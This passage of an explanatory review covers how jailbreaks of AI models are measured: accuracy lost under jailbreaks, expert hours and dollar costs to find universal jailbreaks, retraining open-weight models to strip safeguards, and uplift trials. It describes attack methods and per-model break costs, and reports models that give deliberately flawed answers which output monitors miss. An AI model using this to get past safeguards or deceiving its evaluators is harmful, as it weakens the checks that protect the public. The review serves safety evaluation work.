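*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss and introduced a way to measure it that doesn't require judging harmfulness. The paper identifies two problems with grading harmful answers directly. Most graders lack the expertise to tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and even an expert can't tell how much a jailbreak degraded an answer without seeing what the same model would have written with no safeguards.

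They therefore used questions with known answers, including 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems. They first recorded how many the ordinary model got right. Then they made it refuse the whole subject, either by instruction or by further training, and attacked it with eight kinds of jailbreak. Among the answers that got through, they counted the correct ones:

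jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

Leaving refusals out of the jailbroken accuracy keeps the quality of the answers separate from the strength of the attack.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under an attack in which a second AI model keeps rewording the request, the tax (the share of normal accuracy lost) was 91%, leaving accuracy at about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. But retraining the model to undo its refusals barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training had not itself damaged the model's abilities.

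Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic is rather artificial. For a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards would refuse them. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only those the model could solve in that form. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

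The tax had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. The rewording attack that did so badly on maths was also one of the two best on StrongREJECT. The difference between the two kinds of test probably explains much of this. A maths problem has one right answer, and a small change in wording can make that answer impossible to reach, whereas a judge that scores text on how specific and convincing it is may still give a high score to a fluent answer to a slightly different question.

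### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether the tax persists on more capable models. They tested five of the company's Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked real safeguards. The questions came from five harmless multiple-choice sets, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of wording the question and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would also look for the best wording.

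The loss shrank steadily as the models got stronger, though not on every set. The table gives the average over all five sets and the results for the DNA cloning set, which requires long chains of reasoning. The percentages lost are calculated from the accuracies Zhu and colleagues published.

| Model | Average loss, all five sets | Cloning: no jailbreak | Cloning: jailbroken | Cloning: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
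| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 8% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

The cloning questions accounted for nearly two thirds of the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. On the other four sets, it lost about 3.5% on average. Even when jailbroken, it did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

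Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend: the tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B version. Both results may well be right. Of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the text with a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. Stronger models decode it better and so lose less. But if an attack rewords a question and makes it vaguer, a stronger model may be unable to recover the lost detail.

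The type of task also seems to matter. Averaged over the models, the loss was 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall, and 21.8% on a set of hard science questions that need more reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, did not find a larger loss on harder maths. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked through open-ended biology tasks with tools. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. They adapted the jailbreaks to this setting fairly crudely, and a skilled attacker might lose much less.

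Multiple-choice questions probably make the losses look smaller than they would be for someone asking open questions. In the two-step versions of the test, the model saw the answer options in plain text after it had reasoned about the disguised question. Guessing also raises the scores. On the biosecurity questions, which have four options each, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33%. Counting only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, the loss is 47%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking only from about 2% to 3%. So weak models may lose more ability than the published figures show, but the finding that strong models keep most of their ability on this kind of question seems reliable, at least for Claude.

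### What a safety argument can assume

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a jailbreak will degrade a model's answers. They think a developer should discount the risk from a jailbroken model only after measuring how much the answers degrade for that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

An average over many jailbreaks is a poor guide here because attackers can choose which one to use. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so their effect on answer quality matters little for its deployed models. One automated attack got past the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. It reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three models that the filters protect, and by 2% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The versions that evaded the filters best did not damage the answers more than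 other versions did.

In the earlier example of a filter that lets 5% of attacks through, Haiku 4.5's average loss would cut the average yield to about 3.3% of what the unprotected model gives. A loss of 2% would only cut it to 4.9%, which adds practically nothing to a safety argument.

Small losses in accuracy could matter more in a long project. On the hard science questions, jailbreaks lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking from 92.4% to 87.3%. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, their chance of success would fall from about 45% to 26%, assuming that errors are independent and that the user never notices one, asks again or consults another source. A developer could argue that these losses hinder long projects, but the argument would need evidence from long tasks, and so far there is little beyond the preliminary test with tools.

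Some researchers try to degrade the answers on purpose. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training with Honeypots* that jailbroken models usually give correct, usable answers. They trained models to prefer "honeypots", answers that look harmful but are useless in practice, whenever the safeguards fail. On Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, attacks then succeeded slightly less often, and human raters found the remaining answers less actionable and often nonsensical. The paper reports no loss of performance on normal tasks. Because the defence, rather than a clumsy attack, makes these answers less useful, a better jailbreak would not necessarily make them useful again. The published tests cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the method would work on a much stronger model.

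### Wrong answers that graders accept

An evaluator can credit a defence for degrading a model's output only if the grader recognises the degradation. One of Pandey and colleagues' examples is a set of instructions for writing hate mail that begins with finding "invisible stamps that only exist on Tuesdays". Four automated judges, including StrongREJECT's, classified the instructions as harmful, but a human did not.

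Subtle errors are harder to catch. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate mistakes, and that more capable models do this better. No output-only monitor tested caught these answers, but probes of the models' internal activity could reliably detect them. The jailbreak tax can also miss this behaviour when it is measured on harmless questions. A model that sabotages only its answers to harmful requests would show no loss on those questions, so the test would overstate what a misuser gets.

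Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 such deliberately wrong answers and gave them to several graders. StrongREJECT's method accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, which is not very surprising because it rates whether an answer is convincing and these answers were meant to convince. A plain AI judge accepted 57.8%, and letting it search the web lowered this only to 57.1%. Wu and colleagues' own method splits an answer into steps, checks each against web sources and examines whether the order makes sense. It still accepted 42.2%. They did not verify that every answer was wrong, so some of these acceptances may be correct.

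Most graders also miss steps that are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues shuffled the steps of ordinary how-to guides so that the procedures no longer worked. StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had accepted, compared with 61.0% for their own method. They then rechecked answers that four public benchmarks had labelled successful, and rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the answers sampled from three benchmarks and none from the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 answers, and the percentages measure disagreement between graders, not proven mistakes in the original labels. Wu and colleagues also admit that their method accepts steps such as "drill a hole", which are true but too vague to follow.

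Human graders may also miss errors in answers that look plausible. On 262 human-labeled answers, StrongREJECT's method and Wu and colleagues' method agreed with the labels about equally well. But if the labelers also judged mainly by plausibility, this comparison would not show which method was better at spotting errors.

An error that the user can't see helps a defender more than an obvious one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Constitutional Classifiers* that non-experts usually can't verify scientific claims, and conclude that an attack seriously helps them only if it is reliable. Experts could correct the mistakes but would also need less help. Only trials with people can show how much either group would gain.

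### Partial answers

Sharma and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, graded answers by comparing them with those of the pre-mitigation model. They invited outsiders to attack a Claude model protected by filters, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI model turned the pre-mitigation model's answers to the same questions into a list of key points for each question. A grader then counted how many of those points an attacker's answer contained and compared the count with the pre-mitigation model's average.

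The result depended on how much detail Sharma and colleagues required. When answers needed at least half as much detail as the pre-mitigation model's, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions, though none answered all ten. No report answered more than five when answers needed about as much detail as that model's.

Either threshold can miss what an attacker could assemble from several answers. If three answers each contained a different third of the key points, all three would fail the half-detail test, yet together they would contain every point. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously, because it built its reference answers for grading by breaking harmful questions into less harmful ones and combining what the models knew without triggering refusals. Wu and colleagues grade one response at a time and leave combinations to future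 work. Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports, which raised the best result at the stricter threshold from five questions to six. This shows what one person could get by using different jailbreaks for different questions, but it does not test whether partial answers to the same question would add up to a complete one.

### Relative and absolute scores

Scoring answers relative to the pre-mitigation model is the better way to find out whether a mitigation did anything, because otherwise a weak model looks well protected when it just doesn't know the answers. The comparison can also separate how much the attack degraded the answers from how much the safeguard did. When Sharma and colleagues sent a sample of the red team's prompts to the pre-mitigation model, only about 16% of its answers reached half the usual detail, so about 84% of the prompts failed without any safeguards.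 The attackers had apparently changed the questions so much to get past the filters that even an unprotected model no longer gave the wanted answer. Refusal training alone lowered the 16% only to about 14%, and adding both filters lowered it to 0.5%.

Relative scores can mislead too. If the pre-mitigation model's answers are wrong, a list of key points drawn from them gives credit for the same errors. Attackers can also game the list. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring answers were very long or answered a harmless paraphrase of the question, and they judged many of these much less useful than their scores implied.

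The baseline also rises as models improve, so attackers can get more correct answers even when the relative loss grows. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, an attacker's accuracy on the cloning questions rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, while the relative loss rose from 17% to 25%. A developer that promised to keep jailbroken answers below 80% of the model's full ability would therefore have failed with Opus 4.5 and passed with Opus 4.6.

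An absolute scale would show that increase, and it is more relevant for deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable, but it is hard to choose a meaningful threshold. StrongREJECT's top score corresponds to what a person could find online in an hour, which is a sensible standard for comparing jailbreaks but is of very little use for judging answers about weapons. A useful absolute threshold would have to come from the threat model, for example by specifying which steps of a dangerous process an answer must get right before it helps a novice.

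Developers can report both kinds of score because they have the pre-mitigation model. Outside researchers usually lack access to it, so they use harmless substitute tasks or open-weight models modified to remove refusals. Nikolić and colleagues have asked leading developers to give researchers access to versions without safeguards, so that they can measure the loss on harmful tasks.

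## The time and money needed to get around a safeguard

Circumvention cost measures how hard a jailbreak was to find, whereas grading the jailbroken model's answers shows only how much the jailbreak is worth to an attacker. The criterion assumes that someone with enough skill and patience can get past any safeguard, so it counts a safeguard as successful if getting past it takes more time, money or computing than the attackers in the threat model would spend. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take the idea from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its "work factor", the computing effort an adversary needs to break it.

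The assumption has held so far. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards would have.

### Finding, reusing and copying a bypass

The time and money needed to get around a safeguard depend on whether an attacker has to find a bypass, already has one, or can copy somebody else's. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes *F* minutes, each use takes *r* minutes, and the jailbreak works *u* times before the developer blocks it. The average time per use, including the search, is then *F*/*u* + *r* minutes. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find adds about four minutes to each request if it works 100 times, but 84 minutes if it works five times.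 A developer can therefore increase the average time per use by making jailbreaks harder to find or by blocking them sooner.

Someone who copies a jailbreak avoids *F* altogether. In May 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. People who reused the jailbreak probably needed little more than a web search to find it.

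Copying works less well against developers who keep up with public attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a later FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected that published prompts would often fail if sent word for word, because companies block the exact versions that circulate widely. They therefore wrote a new version of each prompt that used the same mechanism. Rewriting a prompt this way takes more skill than copying it but much less than inventing a technique.

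The market price of a bypass is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters, which gives some idea of what a finder could earn legally. FAR.AI has published much lower dollar figures, but these estimate the cost of searching for a bypass, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

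### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute's best-known result compares two models released six months apart. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took about 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two attacks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%.

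However, the two times measure different kinds of work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, explains that the testers used a public attack they already knew on the first model. On the second, they had to develop a new and complex one. The 40-fold ratio therefore compares the time needed to reuse a known attack with the time needed to develop a new one, and blocking known attacks may account for a good part of the increase. That would still be a real gain against novices, who depend on public attacks. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

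The institute published only one time per model, and luck can make a single search short or long. The two times are decent evidence that the second model was harder for this team to break, but very weak evidence of how much harder it was. Suppose that a tester is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of work, however long the search has already lasted. If the two models were equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first is 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%. Under the same assumption about testers, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from just above 1 to about 1,600.

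The comparison says even less about the rate of progress in general. The institute offered the pair as an example of improvement in *certain* systems, and its other comparisons show how much depends on the choice of pair:

| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
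| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

A company could truthfully report that its model resisted attacks for hours on one subject, even if the model takes ten minutes to break on most others. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the improvements in robustness mostly to the effort companies put into particular defences.

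Davies calls time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric". He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If testers improve between two tests, the change in time-to-attack will understate how much the defence has improved. For someone worried about current misuse, though, the relevant figure is the time that today's attackers need.

Later results do not continue the upward trend, but they mostly concern cyberattacks, to which the 2025 comparison does not apply. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking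 whether the final version worked.

For OpenAI's next model, the *GPT-5.6* system card reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). This figure measures the defender's effort and does not show how long an outsider would need. According to the security vendor Penligent, the same system card says that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

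Automation may also make expert hours a less useful unit. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, producing a new jailbreak is mainly a matter of running it, so dollars or computing would be a better measure.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, ranks models by the dollars an attacker would spend searching for a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested four leading closed models with 1,000 combinations chosen at random and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

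The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on all 72.

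| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is what the team spent on queries to a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement of the leaderboard leads with these averages, and adds that the figure for Grok falls to $24 in the cyber domain. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and finding 60 variations of the same trick is not like finding 60 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before confirming the first one:

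cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker works as the team did, starting with a quick screen of eight attempts per combination. A combination that passes gets 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly confident that it clears the 75% bar. If a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, the attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, compared with 103 for an attacker who fully tests every one.

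| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

No domain costs less than $300 for Gemini on this estimate, so the headline claim that both models broke for under $300 holds only for the simple average. The ranking of domains also changes. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain at $24 by the first method, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains at $206 by the second. The second method gives less weight to near-duplicates and to combinations that barely meet the threshold, and either adjustment could explain the reversal. The ranking of models is much more stable. Grok remained cheaper to break than Gemini, and Gemini cheaper than the other two, at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. For example, an attacker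 who skipped the screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's announcement also says that a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical paper does not support this. It counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

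The team's automated judge rarely counted a failure as a success, but people who checked 600 answers found that it missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly over the answers, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score only about 67%, below the bar. The misses are evidently not spread that evenly, since ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The drop from ten to none therefore probably reflects a real improvement in Grok 4.5, which was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. But finding none is less reassuring in biology than it would be elsewhere, because the judge missed a larger share of the successes there.

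The dollar figures cover only the fees for sending requests to the model. They leave out the labour of building the software, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has, and the cost of replacing accounts if the developer closes them. The real cost would be higher for most attackers but lower for one with the expert's skill, because 77% of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. The team also did not check whether the answers were correct, so the figures show the cost of getting detailed, relevant answers, which may not be usable.

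### When testers find nothing

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than about $14,200, if one exists. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be (1 − *p*)^1000. This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.003, so after 1,000 failures one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker would then expect to try at least about 330 combinations before succeeding, and multiplying that number by the cost of each trial gives the minimum cost.

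The result is a lower bound, and the true cost may be much higher or the search may never succeed. The paper gives the same $14,200 for all twelve pairs of model and domain in which no universal jailbreak was found, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't be used to rank them. FAR.AI's "more than a hundredfold" gap between models is also rather loose, because it compares an average for the weakest model with a lower bound for the strongest.

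More importantly, the bound applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, partly because of their cost, although it notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says that this is not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, including cyber, while the AI Security Institute's experts found one for cyber in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have fixed that vulnerability before FAR.AI ran its tests, but it is at least as likely that the experts used an attack outside FAR.AI's collection.

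According to a headline about Cisco's test from around the same time, no AI model fully resists questions about bioweapons. This is consistent with the leaderboard, because a model that fails against a few attacks may still have no known jailbreak that works on three quarters of the requests in a domain.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues developed, show how much a failure to find a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. In the first test, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of the pre-mitigation model's answers. None of the 405 people Anthropic invited found one in more than 3,000 hours of work. The central estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

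In 2026 Sharma and colleagues described an improved system, Constitutional Classifiers++. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attacker who got answers to all eight with half that detail could have succeeded under the first study's rule but not under this one.

| Test | What counts as universal | Effort | Found |
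|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, to December 2025 | Reliable answers across a range of harmful requests, nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's | From 10 minutes to more than 7 hours in the published examples | In every system |
| Sharma and colleagues, first system | All ten questions, half the usual detail | Over 3,000 hours in total | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, second system | All eight questions, comparable detail | Over 1,700 hours in total | No |
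| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% of the 72 goals in one domain | 1,500 combinations per model | In two of four models |

The first Anthropic result might have been different under FAR.AI's 75% rule, because a jailbreak that answered only eight or nine of the ten questions, with half the usual detail, would have counted as a success. Sharma and colleagues chose a demanding rule because they were worried about novices, who would need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. An expert stuck on two steps might be satisfied with much less help.

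Sharma and colleagues also set aside one apparent success. A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly, pieces of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer, and one reported attack appeared universal because of this. They attributed the success to the surrounding software, not the filter. That is fair if the purpose is to evaluate the filter's training, but a real attacker would still have got the answers, so the deployed system failed when judged by the time and money needed to get around it.

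The statistical reasoning behind FAR.AI's $14,200 can also give a lower bound in hours. If 3,000 hours of searching produced nothing, and every hour had the same chance of success, the average time to find a universal jailbreak would be at least about 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. For the second system's 1,700 hours, the bound would be about 570. But the hours did not all have the same chance of success. The central estimate of total hours is about 12 for each of the 405 people invited, and many of them may have spent that time trying the same first ideas. One specialist working for several months could get further. Davies mentions that his team worked with Anthropic on the classifiers and found a number of attacks, which the two organisations then worked to fix. So a bound of 1,000 hours may be reasonable for the kind of person who joined the programme, but it shouldn't be applied to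 a dedicated team.

The safeguard also adds to the developer's expenses and blocks some ordinary users' harmless requests. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of normal traffic and needed one fortieth as much computing as the filter that Sharma and colleagues used as their baseline. This 40-fold saving in the defender's computing is unrelated to the 40-fold rise in attack time that the AI Security Institute reported.

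### Computing as a measure of effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring an attacker's effort in computing operations. In their example, an attacker asks two models to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries scores both as broken, although the second took ten times the effort. Counting tries doesn't fully solve the problem, because one try with an elaborate attack can take far more computing than one with a simple attack.

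The researchers estimate the computation for each step of an attack from the models' size and the length of the text. Producing or reading text takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *L* is the number of tokens. Attacks that work backwards through the model's weights need about 4*NL* more operations for that step. They then plot the share of harmful requests for which an attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. Their main summary figure is the average computation at which that share reaches 50%.

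The tests covered ten open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with up to ten steps per request. The table gives some of the HarmBench results, in trillions of operations. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

| Model | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
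| Tulu 3 8B, first training stage after the base model | 50% not reached | 50% not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50% not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient-based attack cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the template attack cost only 2.8 times as much. The smaller increase matters more because an attacker can choose the cheapest method. By the same reasoning, extra safety training gave Qwen3 4B slightly more protection. It raised the cost of the cheapest attack by about 16%, although it made the model much easier to break with the gradient-based attack, probably because the training had covered only attacks in ordinary language. The final version of Tulu 3 cost half as much to break with templates as the version from the first stage of training, so later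 training had undone part of the protection.

An average across categories can also hide weak spots. Template attacks on the SafeRL model needed about five times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on harassment, the best protected category, as on cybercrime, the worst protected. The AI Security Institute found that the hours of expert work needed were similarly uneven.

In absolute terms, all these attacks take very little computation. Running the gradient-based attack on 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics card, or one to three minutes per request, and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds. Nobody would abandon a harmful project over a difference of that size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also do not count the labour of inventing the attacks, which makes up most of the AI Security Institute's measure, and they tested no attacks designed around a particular defence.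 Computation is a good common unit for comparing automated attacks on the same model, but it would show how much a safeguard deters attackers only for models that take vastly more of it to break.

### Retraining open-weight models

Computation matters more for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can retrain them. To test a safeguard that removes an ability or makes the model refuse, researchers retrain the protected model on harmful material and check it at intervals. They measure the safeguard's durability by how many training steps, or how much computation, it takes for the removed ability to return.

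*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described its method as the first to withstand rigorous red-teaming of this kind, both for restricting knowledge about weapons and for preserving refusals. Qi and colleagues soon argued in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that durability is very difficult to evaluate and that such tests can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. An attacker can vary the training data, the learning rate and many other settings, and needs only one combination that works. Researchers report the lowest number of training steps that worked among the settings they tried, so that number is an upper bound on what a skilled attacker would need.

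Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Defences against retraining are designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something new, but a model has usually acquired a good deal of harmful knowledge in its original training. Kuo and colleagues used simple, well-known attacks that involve no retraining. On three sets of harmful requests, these attacks raised success rates against the protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. At the upper end of that range, the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model, so the number of retraining steps is irrelevant.

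Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids part of this objection, since no jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main study of this approach. The AI Security Institute treats it as early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while it retains harmless ones, but considers it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. An attacker can still supply the missing material by retraining the model or giving it documents to work from.

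Even a safeguard that survives a lot of retraining may take little time or money to remove. Ehghaghi and colleagues count training as about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 7 billion parameters regains a removed ability only after retraining on 100 million tokens, the retraining takes 6 × 7 billion × 100 million, or about 4 × 10^18, operations. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about 12 hours. Collecting suitable training text could well be the bigger obstacle, and a count of training steps doesn't measure that.

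Attackers also need to remove the safeguard only once, because whoever does so can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. The original developer can't patch copies already in circulation, so *u* in the earlier formula has no limit and the average time and money needed per use falls towards *r*. For this reason, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) argues that developers should evaluate what their open-weight models can do with the safeguards removed. It found no sign in public documents that the leading developers were doing so rigorously.

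## Trials that measure uplift in people

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task and compare those who have AI with those who don't, to learn what an attacker can do with a model's answers. The price of a jailbreak shows only what an attacker must spend to get an answer.

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. Randomisation makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more able or motivated, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the AI. The researchers also register their main outcome before seeing any results. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever favoured their view. If AI made no difference to any of 20 independent outcomes, at least one would still look statistically significant at the usual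 5% level about 64% of the time.

In uplift trials, unlike most drug trials, it is hard to keep the control group from getting the treatment. People in that group can open a chatbot at home, talk to someone in the other group, or read AI-written text in their search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about all three. Each gives the control group some help from AI and so makes uplift look smaller than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other threats, such as a developer updating the model mid-study or a scoring method that rewards long, fluent answers more than skill.

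### One laboratory trial and several verdicts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 people also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

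The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless or low-risk materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI for the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

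The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table shows the result for this outcome alongside others from the same trial. A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect.

| Outcome | Status | AI group | Internet group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Main outcome, registered before the trial | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
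| Growing cells, everyone | Secondary, fixed before researchers knew who was in which group | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended throughout | Supporting analysis, fixed at the same stage | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Average gain on a typical task | Devised after the results | – | – | 1.42-fold (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Intermediate steps completed | Exploratory | Ahead on 21 of 22 | Ahead on 1 of 22 | No single test |

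The first row is the result Hong and colleagues had committed to in advance, and it shows no sign that AI helped. But there were only nine successes, four with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

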